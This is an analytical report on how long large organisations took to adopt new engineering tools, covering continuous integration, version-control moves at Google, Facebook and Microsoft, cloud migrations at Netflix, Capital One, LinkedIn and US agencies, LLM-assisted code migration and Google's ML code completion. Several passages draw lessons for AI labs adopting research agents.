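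The 40% figure for overall adoption is now ten years old, and none of the later studies described here replaces it. *An Analysis of 35+ Million Jobs of Travis CI* (2019) counted 272,917 projects that ran jobs on Travis CI, the most popular service in the 2016 study, between the end of September 2018 and late January 2019. Travis CI had claimed more than 300,000 projects by 2016, but that number presumably included dormant ones, so the two counts don't show whether use was growing. Some projects stopped using Travis CI or switched to another service. *A Conceptual Replication of Continuous Integration Pain Points* (Widder, Hilton and colleagues, 2019) used data on 6,239 projects to study which ones left. *Using Continuous Integration Techniques in Open Source Projects* (Wróbel, Szymukowicz and Weichbroth, 2023) still described adoption among open-source projects as uneven.

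### Why one company took a year

The industry took fifteen years to go from CruiseControl to a measured adoption share of at least 40%. Facebook took one year to go from deciding on a tool to running it on every web server. Most of that gap comes from complementary changes, the changes in skills, processes or infrastructure that a tool needs before it brings benefits.

By April 2016 Facebook had automated tests, a release team and switches for turning off faulty features, and it had been releasing the site at least daily for years. Most of its engineers had little to learn, because they merged code as before and just stopped asking for a place in the next release. The extra work fell on the people who ran the release and testing systems. Somebody starting a small open-source project might have none of this infrastructure and would have to write the tests first. If the move is counted from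 2007, when Facebook's earlier release system served a handful of engineers, it took ten years.

Google is the better test of this explanation, because it built nearly the same thing twice. The Unit Test Framework and TAP were both central services that ran the company's tests on dedicated machines. Engineers ignored the Unit Test Framework in the early 2000s but adopted TAP in 2010. By then, they had learned to write tests, and most of their teams had someone who cared whether those tests passed. TAP was also far faster and could identify the change that had caused a failure, so better technology explains part of the difference, though Bland's history doesn't show how much. But that technology relied on build tools that Google had introduced two years earlier.

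The industry looks slower than it was partly because some projects that rarely change will never adopt continuous integration. A third of the non-users told Hilton and colleagues that their projects changed too rarely to need it. Nobody knows what share of projects will eventually use it, so a 10-to-90 time for the industry would be a guess. Facebook could also change its whole website with a single decision, but authority explains less of the speed at Google, where the volunteers deliberately avoided using it.

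At an AI lab with good automated tests, a coding agent can check ordinary code against them from its first day. Checks on research are harder to write. A test can confirm that a training script runs, but someone has to work out how to detect that an experiment measured the wrong thing, or that the model had already seen the answers during training. Without those checks, a lab's rollout is more likely to take around five years, as Google's did, than around one year, as Facebook's did.

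## Moving to new version control and build systems at Google, Microsoft and Meta

A new version control system moves the code itself, so everyone who works on that code has to switch too. Google's test platform and Facebook's faster releases changed only what happened to code after an engineer had written it. Microsoft moved 2,000 Windows engineers in one weekend in 2017, while Google's equivalent move took about four years. Most of that difference disappears if we count the years of preparation separately from the switch.

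### Why everyone has to move together

A version control system stores every version of a company's code and records who changed what. Engineers call the store a repository and each saved change a commit. Some companies give every project its own repository, but Google and Facebook preferred a single shared one so that an engineer who changes a widely used function can update every program that depends on it in the same commit.

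If a company with 5,000 engineers replaced its version control system in a single day, many of them would have half-finished work that existed only in the old system. They would also have thousands of small scripts, written over the years, whose commands might not work in the new system. The review tool, the test service and the release system would all still be set up to fetch code from the old one. Running both systems for long would also be hard, because somebody would have to copy every change from one to the other, in the right order, without losing any.

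A build system is easier to replace gradually than a version control system. It works from small files that list what each program needs. One project can switch while another keeps the old tool, because the code doesn't move. But somebody has to rewrite every project's build files, and a large company may have thousands of projects.

### Google's four years

Google's early employees chose a shared repository, and the company kept it as it grew. Potvin and Levenberg (2016), in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, report that it held about one billion files, including nine million unique source files with two billion lines of code, and had a history of 35 million commits. MacMaster, Claycomb and colleagues, in slides on the article, report that 25,000 developers made 16,000 changes a day and automated systems made another 24,000.

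Google first used Perforce, a commercial version control system, on a single server. By 2011, more than 12,000 people a day were using that server and it was overloaded, according to Yan's *How Google migrated billions of lines of code from Perforce to Piper*, published by the developer-tools company Graphite. Yan also reports that Google considered Subversion, a free system, but its engineers couldn't find a clear way to migrate to it. Potvin and Levenberg write that Google experimented for several years without finding a commercial or open-source system that could handle the load. So Google wrote its own system, Piper, on top of its Spanner database.

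Piper seems to have imitated Perforce closely. *SCCS, TeamWare, BitKeeper, and Git* (Weinberger, 2024) quotes Rob Pike, a long-time Google engineer, who remembers the new system as an internal reimplementation of Perforce that could scale better. Copying Perforce's interface, the set of commands that other programs use to interact with it, raised legal worries. Google therefore used clean-room design, in which programmers work from a description of what the software must do and never see the original code. The similarity presumably let engineers keep many of their commands and scripts, which would have made switching much easier.

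Yan describes the migration as a four-year process that ended in an all-or-nothing cut-over. If it began in 2011, it ended around 2015. Yan's account is the only source for this figure, and he wrote it years later for a company that sells tools to developers, so the evidence doesn't support anything more precise than "about four years".

### Facebook's choice of Mercurial

In 2012, Facebook's engineers projected the growth of the company's main repository a few years ahead and concluded that their set-up, a Subversion server with a copy in Git, would soon slow everyone down (Facebook, 2014). The repository was already many times larger than the Linux kernel, which had 17 million lines of code in 2013, and the company was releasing code twice a day.

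Facebook's engineers already knew Git, the most widely used version control system. According to a blogger's notes on a Facebook talk, the company built a bridge in 2007 that let them work in Git while their changes went to Subversion. But Blewitt (2014), in *Facebook makes Mercurial faster than Git*, points out that neither Git nor its close relative Mercurial was designed for one huge repository. Both normally give each engineer a full copy of the history, which gets slower to fetch and search as the company grows.

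Facebook would have preferred to improve Git. Stacoviak's *Facebook, Mercurial or Git?* quotes the company as saying that its engineers looked hard at doing so but decided that Git's internals would be difficult to work with for such an ambitious project. They improved Mercurial instead, contributing more than 500 patches, according to DevX. They also connected it to Watchman, a program that monitors files for changes, so that Mercurial no longer had to check every file to find the ones an engineer had edited. Another extension left most of the history on the server until someone needed it.

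By January 2014, about two years after its projection, Facebook was describing this work in public, but the change was not complete. According to the same notes, the server code and the two phone apps had separate Git repositories, and engineers had copied code between them until nobody was sure who owned what. At the time of the talk, Facebook was "mere weeks" from combining all three in one Mercurial repository. The notes link to a blog post from September 2014, so the talk probably took place in late 2014 or later. The move to a combined repository therefore took most of a year or more beyond the two years that the announcement suggests.

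Facebook, by then called Meta, later also replaced its build system, Buck, which it had written in Java. It wrote the successor, Buck2, in Rust and published the code in April 2023. Meta reported that Buck2 built programs twice as fast in its internal tests, but this does not show how long Meta's many projects took to switch.

### Windows on Git

Microsoft chose Git and then had to solve the problem that Facebook had avoided. The choice came out of several years of planned work on its engineers' tools, which Microsoft had committed to "a couple of years" before Brian Harry, the vice-president in charge of its developer services, wrote *Scaling Git (and some back story)* (2017). Harry complained that teams were building similar tools in parallel and could not fund any of them properly. Engineers also found it hard to move between teams that worked in different ways.

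Microsoft said it picked Git because the software community and its own customers were moving to it (InfoQ, 2017). Harry called scale the most concrete argument against Git. The Windows code contained about 3.5 million files and took up about 300 GB as a Git repository, and some 4,000 engineers worked on it. Git would have copied the whole repository to each engineer's machine. Under the old internal system, Source Depot, the code was split among more than 40 separate stores, and engineers needed an extra tool to work across them, according to Harry (quoted in OSnews).

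Microsoft built the Git Virtual File System (GVFS), which shows engineers all 3.5 million files as if they were on their own disks, but downloads each file only when an engineer or a program opens it. An engineer working on the Start menu, for example, never downloads most of the printer code. Microsoft also had to modify Git and write a driver to connect GVFS to the operating system.

| Date in 2017 | State of the move |
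|---|---|
| Early February | Microsoft publishes part of GVFS, which still relies on a pre-release driver |
| Between February and May | The 2,000 engineers of the OneCore team switch over a weekend |
| Late May | More than 3,500 of about 4,000 Windows engineers use the new system |

When Microsoft (2017) published that code in February, it advised outsiders to try GVFS in a virtual machine and not in production. Harry later admitted that the system was still unproven. His team had tested it on some big repositories, but few engineers had used it, and they had "only conviction that it was going to work".

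On 24 May Microsoft (2017) announced that it had "largely completed" the rollout over the previous three months. The Register's *Windows is now built on Git, but Microsoft has found some bottlenecks* (2017) reported the OneCore weekend, and BestHub's *Microsoft's Largest Git Repository and the Role of GVFS* gives the total of 3,500. Subtracting OneCore leaves about 1,500 people who switched before or after that weekend. The Register also reported that Microsoft had been fixing performance problems during the rollout and that another fix to GVFS was still to come. Microsoft's earlier tests had evidently missed some of the problems that arose when several thousand people used the system for daily work.

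InfoQ's *Microsoft Has Moved the Windows Code Repo to Git* (2017) said that Microsoft had "completed" the move, though up to 500 engineers had yet to switch. Windows took a weekend, three months or more than two years to adopt Git, depending on the dates one picks.

### Preparation and switching

| | Google, to Piper | Facebook, to Mercurial | Microsoft, Windows to Git |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation began | About 2011 | About 2012 | About 2015 |
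| Length of preparation | About four years, including the switch | About two years | About two years |
| Switch | One all-or-nothing cut-over | Main repository by January 2014, phone apps later | Three months, with 2,000 people in one weekend |

Each company spent its preparation time building software it could not buy. Google built a whole system, Facebook rebuilt parts of Mercurial, and Microsoft built GVFS. A firm with a hundred engineers could have installed Git in an afternoon and spent the rest of the month helping its staff use it. The long timelines therefore reflect the extra work required of the largest users of a kind of tool, and are weak evidence that engineers resist new tools.

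The switches were quick because preparation had removed most reasons for delay. Engineers at Google and Facebook already knew similar commands, and Windows engineers could open their files as usual. None of the three companies could let its engineers switch one at a time over several years, the way Google's teams had adopted automated testing. Because the companies were taking the old systems away, a quick switch is weak evidence that engineers liked the new ones.

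How quickly an AI lab can adopt a research assistant depends a lot on how much new infrastructure the assistant needs. A lab that already has coding agents can switch them to a new model without moving anyone's code. But if agents are to run experiments unattended, someone has to build systems to limit their access, allocate chips and record what they did. That work is more like building GVFS than like moving the OneCore team over a weekend.

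### Whether AI shortens a migration

Replacing version control is unusual among migrations, most of which consist of making a similar edit in thousands of places. Those edits are tedious for people and well suited to an AI model. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied a migration of this more common kind in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*.

Google identifies things like users and advertising campaigns by number. Many of its programs stored these numbers in 32 bits, which in the usual format can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647, so a business that keeps adding campaigns eventually runs out of numbers. Storing them in 64 bits fixes this, but every program that handles them may then need editing, sometimes in places where the number's name never appears. Google's developers once spent about two years changing a single type of number by hand.

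The new system ran every night:

1. **Find.** A code index lists every place that uses the number, then every place that uses those places, up to five steps away.
2. **Sort.** Simple rules set aside the places that clearly need no change. Developers look at the ones that the rules can't classify.
3. **Edit.** A version of Google's Gemini model, trained further on Google's own code, rewrites each file. It makes three attempts.
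4. **Check.** The system discards any edit that doesn't build or that fails the tests, along with edits that only rearrange the spacing.
5. **Review.** A developer inspects what is left, corrects it and sends it to the engineers who own the code.

Over twelve months, three developers used it to migrate 39 types of number, making 595 code changes. The model produced 36% of these changes alone and another 38% that people then corrected. Developers wrote the remaining 26% themselves. The model made 69% of the edits, measured by characters. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 80% for the same kind of work, perhaps because it counts a different set of changes.

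The three developers estimated that the system halved the total time. Nobody timed them, and they had helped to develop the system by giving feedback, so the estimate may overstate the savings. Two of the 39 migrations accounted for half of all the characters edited. Those two also needed a slow release to users, which the system did not speed up.

Nikolov and colleagues also describe a migration of old tests to a newer testing library, JUnit 4. It covered 5,359 files and more than 149,000 lines of code in three months, and about 87% of the model's code was committed unchanged. Such migrations at Google could otherwise take quarters or years. Human review was the slowest part, and the team limited how many changes it produced each week to avoid overwhelming reviewers. A year later, *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) still named review as the main bottleneck in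 that project.

Review limits the total gain however good the model is. If a fraction *s* of a project's time goes on work that AI can do, and AI does that work *k* times faster, the project takes

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

of its original time. Say that writing the edits takes 60% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 46% of its original time, so it runs a little over twice as fast. Even instant edits would leave the other 40%. Halving the time, as the Google developers estimated, requires that at least half of the old work was of a kind AI could take over.

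Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has claimed a much larger gain. In *Cloud Next '26*, posted on 22 April 2026, Pichai (2026) wrote that AI agents and engineers working together had completed a "complex code migration" six times faster than was possible a year earlier with engineers alone, The Indian Express reported. Google Cloud identifies it as a move from TensorFlow to JAX, both Google frameworks for building AI models. One agent, the planner, maps the dependencies in the code and orders the work. An orchestrator assigns the steps and handles failures, and a coder writes and builds the new version.

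By the formula, a sixfold gain means that the agents took over at least five-sixths of the old work, or that Google also sped up the rest. Either is possible, since agents that build and test their own code do more for engineers than type. But Google presumably didn't do the migration twice, so the slower time must be an estimate, and outsiders can't check it because Pichai didn't say how long the project took or how many engineers worked on it. Patnaik, Mungamuri and Bhandari similarly report that AI cut the time needed to rewrite 57,000 tests at Salesforce from six years to nine months, but the six years is also an estimate.

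Bloomberg, the financial data company, has published a fuller and less flattering record. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns that began in January 2026. One moved C++ projects from an in-house build system to CMake, a standard one, and the other changed how teams package Python programs. A central team's software wrote the changes, and the team that owned each repository decided whether to accept them.

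| Outcome by 30 June 2026 | Build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened by 30 April | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Bloomberg's software produced pull requests in a few short bursts, but engineers merged them slowly and steadily, and were still doing so two months after the last one arrived. The team estimated that each repository would have taken a person one or two days by hand, so the work was modest but less urgent than the owners' other tasks. The 10.5% understates the benefit. Owners rejected a pull request in 51 Python repositories, but they later made the change themselves in 34 of these, reusing most of the AI's work in 14.

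Testing probably explains much of the gap between the campaigns. In the build system campaign, the software could compile each project and run its tests before asking anyone to review the change. In the Python packaging campaign, a wrong choice might show up only when the program was in actual use, so its owner bore the risk. Corchero and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including that the build campaign started earlier and had an engineer to help reviewers, but they can't separate these from the effect of testing.

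Google has spent several years making its software run on Arm processors as well as the older x86 type. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 38,156 commits involved. Rule-based tools that use no AI produced 84% of them, mostly one-line changes to settings. Early on, 5% of the teams that owned the code refused the change, but the refusal rate fell to 0.6% as they came to trust the tools. In the last phase there were no refusals, because Google approved the changes centrally instead of asking each team. The researchers also built an AI agent to repair the harder failures, and it fixed 30% of the 245 past cases they tried it on.

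Central approval works for a one-line setting that any engineer can check quickly. Research code at an AI lab is harder to test, so it is often closer to Bloomberg's Python packages. If agents change this code faster than researchers can check it, the lab will either build up a queue like Bloomberg's or accept results nobody has verified.

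## Moving to the cloud at Netflix, Capital One, LinkedIn and the US government

Moving to the cloud is also a migration, but it moves programs while customers are using them, along with the programs' data. Engineers can keep their own tools. Netflix's cloud architect, Adrian Cockcroft, told the magazine ;login: in February 2012 that when Netflix moved, it kept Perforce, the version control system that Google had outgrown.

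Netflix took seven years to move to the cloud, and Capital One, a large American bank, took about as long from its first trials. LinkedIn stopped its move after three years. Nearly four years after the White House told US government agencies to move, the agencies that auditors examined still spent only 2% of their IT budgets on cloud services.

### Copying a system or rebuilding it

A company that uses the cloud rents computing power and storage from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which began selling them in 2006, or Microsoft's Azure. Otherwise, it runs its programs on its own machines, in data centres that it owns or leases. An engineer can get another thousand servers in the cloud within minutes, whereas Netflix used to need several weeks to buy and install hardware.

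The disadvantage is that a rented server may disappear with little warning. Ruslan Meshenberg, who joined Netflix in 2011 to work on its move, explains in Increment's *Case studies in cloud migration* that engineers in a data centre know all their machines and try to keep every one running. In the cloud, they have to build a reliable service from servers that may not last.

A theatre that sells tickets through one big program and one database could copy both onto a large rented server over a weekend. If that server failed, ticket sales would stop, just as they would have before. To benefit from the cloud, the theatre would have to split the program into smaller ones for seat maps, payments and emails, run several copies of each and keep the data in more than one place. Meanwhile, its engineers would have to keep the old system running and make sure the two systems never sold the same seat.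 Most of the extra time goes on this rewriting and on running both systems at once.

Raj Patel, who ran cloud engineering at Pinterest and then at the security company Symantec, calls the two approaches "lift-and-shift" and "fix-and-shift". He thinks many lift-and-shift projects fail because companies bring their old way of working with them. Pinterest's software was already designed for rented servers, and the company moved from an older version of Amazon's cloud to a newer one in six months. Symantec, founded in 1982, had 27 data centres to close and many programs that weren't designed for the cloud. Partway through the job, Patel's impression was that it was about five times as hard as Pinterest's move.

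Microsoft's internal IT department also expected one big lift-and-shift at first, according to Microsoft's account. The move took roughly four years, with 10% of systems migrated by month 6, 28% by month 18, 74% by month 36 and more than 90% by month 48, so its 10-to-90 time was about three and a half years. The department moved small applications first and the largest and most complex ones last.

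### Netflix, 2008 to 2016

In August 2008 Netflix, which then made most of its money by mailing DVDs, updated the software on the disks that held its main database. The update corrupted the data, and the company could not ship DVDs for three days. DVD customers could wait, but Netflix had started streaming video the year before, and streaming customers notice an outage at once.

That October Neil Hunt, the chief product officer, met with about a dozen engineers to discuss what to do. Hunt rejected the option of copying the existing system into AWS and improving it there, because Netflix would have kept "a lot of bad architecture and a lot of bad habits". The company chose to build a new system in AWS beside the old one and move one piece at a time, starting with a single web page.

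Netflix explained the move in *Four Reasons We Choose Amazon's Cloud as Our Computing Platform* (2010). Its software needed rebuilding anyway, so moving added less work than it would have at a company whose systems were fine. Netflix wanted its engineers to work on the film service and leave data centres to Amazon. It was also bad at predicting growth, and had revised its public forecast of subscriber numbers three times that year. It expected cloud computing to become the norm and wanted staff with the right skills. Cockcroft adds that staying would also have meant retraining, because running large data centres required new skills too.

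The order of the move, pieced together from Netflix's accounts, Cockcroft's interview and a timeline published by Packt, went roughly from systems that nobody outside would miss to systems that handled money:

| Date | What moved |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Video encoding, log analysis and trial projects |
| 2010 | Sign-up, search and other customer-facing services, simplest first |
| 2011 | Customer service tools, and the master copies of much of the data |
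| 2012 to 2013 | Account pages, then large-scale data analysis |
| Before 2015 | The last of the customer-facing services |
| January 2016 | Billing and payments |

At the end of 2009, AWS handled none of Netflix's customer traffic, and a year later it handled most of it. In April 2010 the New York Times reported that Netflix planned to move most of its web technology to the cloud within two years, as Dempsey noted at the time in *Focusing on the distinctive*. Netflix comfortably beat that plan by traffic, but it took five more years to shut down the last data-centre equipment used for streaming. A forecast based on the 2010 pace would have put the finishing date years too early.

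Netflix moved billing last, partly because it couldn't lose any records or stop charging people during the move. It had billions of rows of records going back to 1997, which changed every minute as members joined, paid and cancelled (Netflix, 2016). Billing also fed the company's accounts, so the new tools had to meet the audit requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting. Engineers had to extend their deployment software to record who changed what before they could use it for billing.

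They began with countries where Netflix had no customers yet. Six new countries started out on a cloud billing system, which copied its records back to the data centre so that the old overnight programs still worked. The team then moved existing customers country by country, from a small one to the United States, which had the most members and the DVD business as well. For each country the engineers followed the same steps:

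1. Block changes to the country's billing records, while members go on watching as usual.
2. Copy the records out of the old database and convert them to the new format.
3. Load them into the cloud database.
4. Allow changes again, now in the cloud.

A separate program compared the old and new records and listed the mismatches. After each practice run, the engineers fixed the faults, deleted the copied data and started again. Some of the old overnight programs couldn't be moved unchanged, because they read their settings from a local disk that a rented server might lose. To rewrite these programs, the engineers had to work through years of accumulated rules.

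Netflix moved its payment records last. Software copied them continuously into a new database for a couple of months, and the test systems ran on that database for many weeks before Netflix switched to it on 4 January 2016. Its engineers later wrote that they had underestimated how much automated testing they needed and had no good way to test the process end to end. Google's experience with testing suggests that they could have lost a lot of time because of this, but they don't say how much.

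Netflix reports that it replaced one large program with hundreds of small services, and that teams could release their own work without central coordination. Its service was available close to 99.99% of the time, and each viewing cost a fraction of what it had in the data centre. The company credits much of this to rebuilding its software. Viewing grew about a thousandfold over the same years, so it is hard to say what Netflix would have achieved if it had stayed in its data centre.

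### Capital One, 2012 to 2020

Capital One started a broad overhaul of its technology in 2012 and tried AWS in its innovation labs in 2013 and 2014. These trials involved a small number of keen engineers, some of whom had used AWS before, writes Terren Peterson, an engineer at the bank, in *Capital One's Cloud Journey Through the Stages of Adoption*. In 2015 the bank put its first real services on AWS, decided that all new applications would run in the cloud, and announced that it aimed to cut its data centres from eight in 2014 to three in 2018.

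This target gave the bank a deadline for retiring its old systems, and Peterson credits it with rallying the staff. In 2019 the bank still had three data centres, and Data Center Knowledge's *Capital One to Shut Down Its Last Three Data Centers Next Year* reported that the bank planned to close them. In November 2020 the bank announced that it had left all eight of its data centres, becoming the first US bank to report doing so.

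Retraining was a large part of the work. A handful of volunteers was enough for the lab, but production services needed many more people who understood AWS. Capital One set up a central team to collect what projects had learned and write a training programme. It tracked how many staff completed the training and how many passed Amazon's certification exams. By the time Peterson wrote, thousands of engineers had completed the training and hundreds were certified. Capital One opened an internal Tech College in 2017, two years after the first production services, so training continued well into the migration.

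Peterson describes close work with Amazon's consultants and product teams, but he doesn't list contract negotiations among the causes of delay. Neither his account nor the bank's own shows that regulators delayed the move. In 2019 somebody stole personal data on about 106 million people that Capital One had stored on AWS, and the FBI accused a former AWS employee. In August 2020 the OCC, the federal office that supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving significant operations to the cloud, and for being slow to correct the problem (OCC, 2020). The Federal Reserve gave the bank's board 90 days to submit a written plan for improving its risk management, CIO Dive reported.

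Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020) dates the transfer that the regulator criticised to around 2015. Capital One moved without the extra year or two that a cautious bank might have taken, and was fined five years later. Proper risk assessment would have slowed the early migration, but it may not have prevented the theft.

Capital One says that its teams went from releasing software monthly or quarterly to several times a day, and that it halved both transaction errors and the time to resolve serious incidents. The head of a part of the bank that sells software lists these gains among the benefits of moving to the cloud. But the bank was also changing how it hired engineers and wrote software in those years, so the cloud may not account for all of the gains.

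### LinkedIn, 2019 to 2022

Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, and in 2019 LinkedIn announced that it would move everything to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Approval for the project, called Blueshift, looked easy to get because Microsoft owned both LinkedIn and Azure. LinkedIn's technology chief, Raghu Hiremagalur, told Business Insider that the move would take about three and a half years.

TechRepublic's *LinkedIn’s Azure move is less about scale* (2019) reported that LinkedIn had about 250,000 servers in five data centres and that the number was growing by a third every year, a rate that would have doubled it by the middle of 2022. Hiremagalur also said that LinkedIn could keep expanding its own data centres without trouble for at least five years, and he called the move an "opportunity, not need". Netflix decided to move after its database broke, whereas LinkedIn had a working system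 and was attracted by features it might use later.

In June 2022 Hiremagalur told staff in a memo that LinkedIn was pausing the move because of demand for Azure, and would leave the capacity to outside customers. CNBC's *LinkedIn shelved planned move to Microsoft Azure* (2023) quotes the memo. One of CNBC's unnamed sources instead attributed the pause to LinkedIn's attempt to use its own software tools on Azure rather than the ones Azure provided.

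Technical trouble and strong demand for Azure are both plausible explanations, and both could be true. In 2019 Hiremagalur wanted LinkedIn's storage and search systems to look much the same to its other engineers after the move, while specialist teams adapted the parts underneath. This spared thousands of people from learning new tools, but the specialists had to make software written for LinkedIn's own machines run on Azure. Strong demand was also a more flattering explanation for Microsoft than technical trouble, so the memo deserves some scepticism.

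In late 2023 LinkedIn said that 100 applications used by its employees ran on Azure and that it used Azure's network to deliver pages. It was also building another data centre. Executives insisted that Blueshift, the project to move LinkedIn's website to Azure, was on hold and not cancelled, but the website had not moved.

### The US government after Cloud First

The US government's Cloud First policy, which the White House announced in December 2010 and set out in a strategy the following February, required agencies to choose a cloud service whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one was available. Each agency had three months to name three services it would move, a year to move the first and 18 months to move all three.

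In July 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on seven of them. All seven had named the services they would move to the cloud and had moved at least one on time, though two expected to miss the final deadline. The GAO also found that the plans for moving existing services had a date for the new service to be available, but none covered switching users over to it or retiring the old one.

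When the GAO reviewed the same agencies again in 2014, the number of cloud services they used had risen from 21 to 101, but cloud services' share of their IT budgets had risen only from 1% to 2%. The agencies had not considered the cloud for about two-thirds of their IT investments. Most of these were older systems already in operation, which officials planned to look at only when they were due for replacement. The policy's deadline for three services led agencies to adopt those and some more, but it did little about the systems that cost the most.

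In 2012 the GAO listed obstacles including federal security requirements, the process of certifying suppliers, a shortage of expertise and the difficulty of moving data between providers. Agencies also struggled to buy services priced by usage, because their budgets were fixed in advance. In 2019 the government replaced Cloud First with Cloud Smart, a strategy focused on security, procurement and workforce skills.

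### Data, skills and permission

Some of these delays came from stored data and services that had to keep running, some from missing skills, and others from needing permission from anyone who could refuse access, money or capacity.

| | Data and running services | Skills | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Billing records that changed constantly | Designing for servers that fail | Audit rules for financial systems |
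| Capital One | Eight data centres of existing applications | Thousands of engineers to train | Little visible delay, then a fine |
| LinkedIn | Its own tools fitted Azure poorly | Giving up control of the hardware | Azure capacity went to paying customers |
| US agencies | Old systems with no plan to retire them | Too few people with expertise | Security approval, supplier certification, budget rules |

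Nobody measured how many months belong in each cell, and some delays fit more than one, such as those from Netflix's audit rules, which mattered because of the data they covered. Still, data and running services probably account for most of Netflix's last year or so, and permission delayed the government more than any of the companies.

Unlike a company moving to the cloud, a lab adopting an AI research assistant doesn't have to convert billions of records or rehearse a switching day, because the assistant can read code, experiment results and training data where they already are. One team can try it for a week and then stop. The lab still has to protect work in progress, because an agent that changes a shared setting could ruin a training run that other people rely on.

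Lack of skills is still an obstacle to adopting AI research assistants, but a smaller one at first. Netflix's engineers had to redesign their software before the cloud was much use to them, whereas a researcher needs almost no training to ask an assistant for a plotting script. Learning to check the work of many agents will take longer. Capital One could also train and test its staff on a fairly stable set of cloud services, while an AI lab may replace its assistant every few months.

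Of these groups, permission carries over most directly to AI research assistants. An assistant that only suggests code needs few rights, but one that runs experiments must be able to start jobs, read results and perhaps open the model's weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are among a lab's most sensitive data. The lab can grant these rights itself in an afternoon, without waiting for a federal supplier certificate. Capital One's experience shows the risk of granting them before anyone has worked out what could go wrong. A lab may have to withdraw access later, as OpenAI did when it restricted its own agents after security incidents.

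Shared computing clusters have the same problem LinkedIn had. A researcher who runs five experiments a week at 1,000 chip-hours each uses 5,000 chip-hours. With an assistant she might prepare 40 experiments, which would need 40,000. The lab still has the same chips, and it also needs them for large training runs and paying customers. Somebody has to decide which experiments wait, and more of them wait when the assistant is faster.

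## Machine-learning code completion at Google and Meta

Code completion requires much less of engineers than moving to the cloud does, because they only have to press a key to accept a suggestion. More than 10,000 Google developers were using the company's machine-learning version by July 2022, and Meta gave its own version to all its engineers over four weeks in spring 2023.

The teams that built the tools worked on them for a year or two before these short rollouts. The tools also did little at first. Google's tool generated about 3% of new code in 2022, and that share grew mainly because the builders kept improving the tool.

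### What completion asks of an engineer

When an engineer pauses while writing code, the editor sends the code before and after the cursor to a model, which predicts what comes next. The prediction appears in grey after the cursor, and the engineer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to dismiss it. The model's developers trained it by hiding part of a line of existing code and having it fill the gap.

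Machine-learning code completion requires almost no other changes to how engineers work. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) point out in *AI in software engineering at Google* that longer suggestions felt natural to developers because editors had been completing single words for years. An engineer doesn't have to move any code, wait for her colleagues to switch or ask for new access rights. Her pull request goes through the same tests and review as before, and she can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance.

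Engineers adopt a tool more slowly when using it takes even a small extra step. Chandra and Tabachnyk report that Google's experiments with features that engineers had to remember to trigger "failed to scale". Engineers do have to trigger Transform Code, which edits selected code according to a written instruction. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, describe a month-long experiment in which Google showed some engineers a floating button for Transform Code whenever they selected code, while others had to use a menu or a keyboard shortcut. Each group had more than 10,000 people. The button increased the number of people who tried the feature by 64%.

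### Google's completion studies

In *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, published in July 2022, Tabachnyk and Nikolov compared more than 10,000 Google developers who had machine-learning code completion with a control group, over three months and across eight programming languages. They measured coding iteration time, the time between one round of building and testing code and the next. Single-line suggestions cut it by 6%, or about 36 seconds of a ten-minute round.

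The result held at a 90% confidence level, which is looser than the usual 95%. The original post also claimed that completion made engineers switch between tasks less often, but Google removed the claim six weeks later because it could not confirm the effect with statistical significance.

Developers accepted 25% of single-line suggestions and 34% of longer ones, counting only those shown for at least three-quarters of a second. It is slightly odd that a tool writing 3% of the code could shorten the cycle by 6%. One possible explanation is that an accepted suggestion also saves the engineer from looking up a function's name or arguments.

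Google's developers had found that suggestions which looked right but didn't compile eroded trust, so they had the older, rule-based completion engine check each suggestion before the engineer saw it. In the programming language Go, about 8% of suggestions contained such errors, and the check removed 80% of these. Over the first six weeks, acceptance of single-line suggestions rose by a factor of 1.9 in languages with the check and 1.3 in languages without it. Removing the faulty suggestions explains little of that gap, because in Go it would have raised acceptance by only about 7% even if engineers had previously rejected every one. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presume the rest came from greater trust.

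| Date | Suggestions accepted | Share of code from completion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 25% (single-line) | About 3% |
| June 2024 | 37% | 50%, leaving out pasted text |
| March 2025 | 45% | 70.6% leaving out pasted text, 28.7% counting it |

Most of this growth seems to have come from changes to the tool. Chandra and Tabachnyk credit larger models, better choices about which code to show the model, and training on records of what engineers had accepted, rejected and corrected. Tabachnyk and colleagues tested some later changes separately, without giving the engineers new training. Reusing recent predictions made suggestions appear sooner and stay stable as the engineer typed, and it raised the share of code written by completion by 41%. Giving the model more relevant context raised that share by another 11% in a two-week experiment, even though the suggestions took longer to arrive.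 Both figures are relative increases, so a 10% share would become about 14% and then about 16%.

#### The randomised trial of 2024

None of this shows how much faster engineers finish a whole task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 96 full-time Google engineers, recruited in June and July 2024. All had at least a year at the company and knew C++. After everyone had completed the same training, the researchers assigned half to work with three AI features and half to work without them. The features were code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that writes code from a plain-language request.

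Each engineer received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines and had to turn it into a service that recorded messages from a made-up product. The task was complete when all the tests passed. It required searching unfamiliar code and editing build files and tests, so it was closer to ordinary work than a short programming puzzle is.

The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, about 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI tools, the researchers estimated a saving of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038) but the adjusted one was not (p = 0.086), so the trial suggests a useful gain but doesn't rule out no effect.

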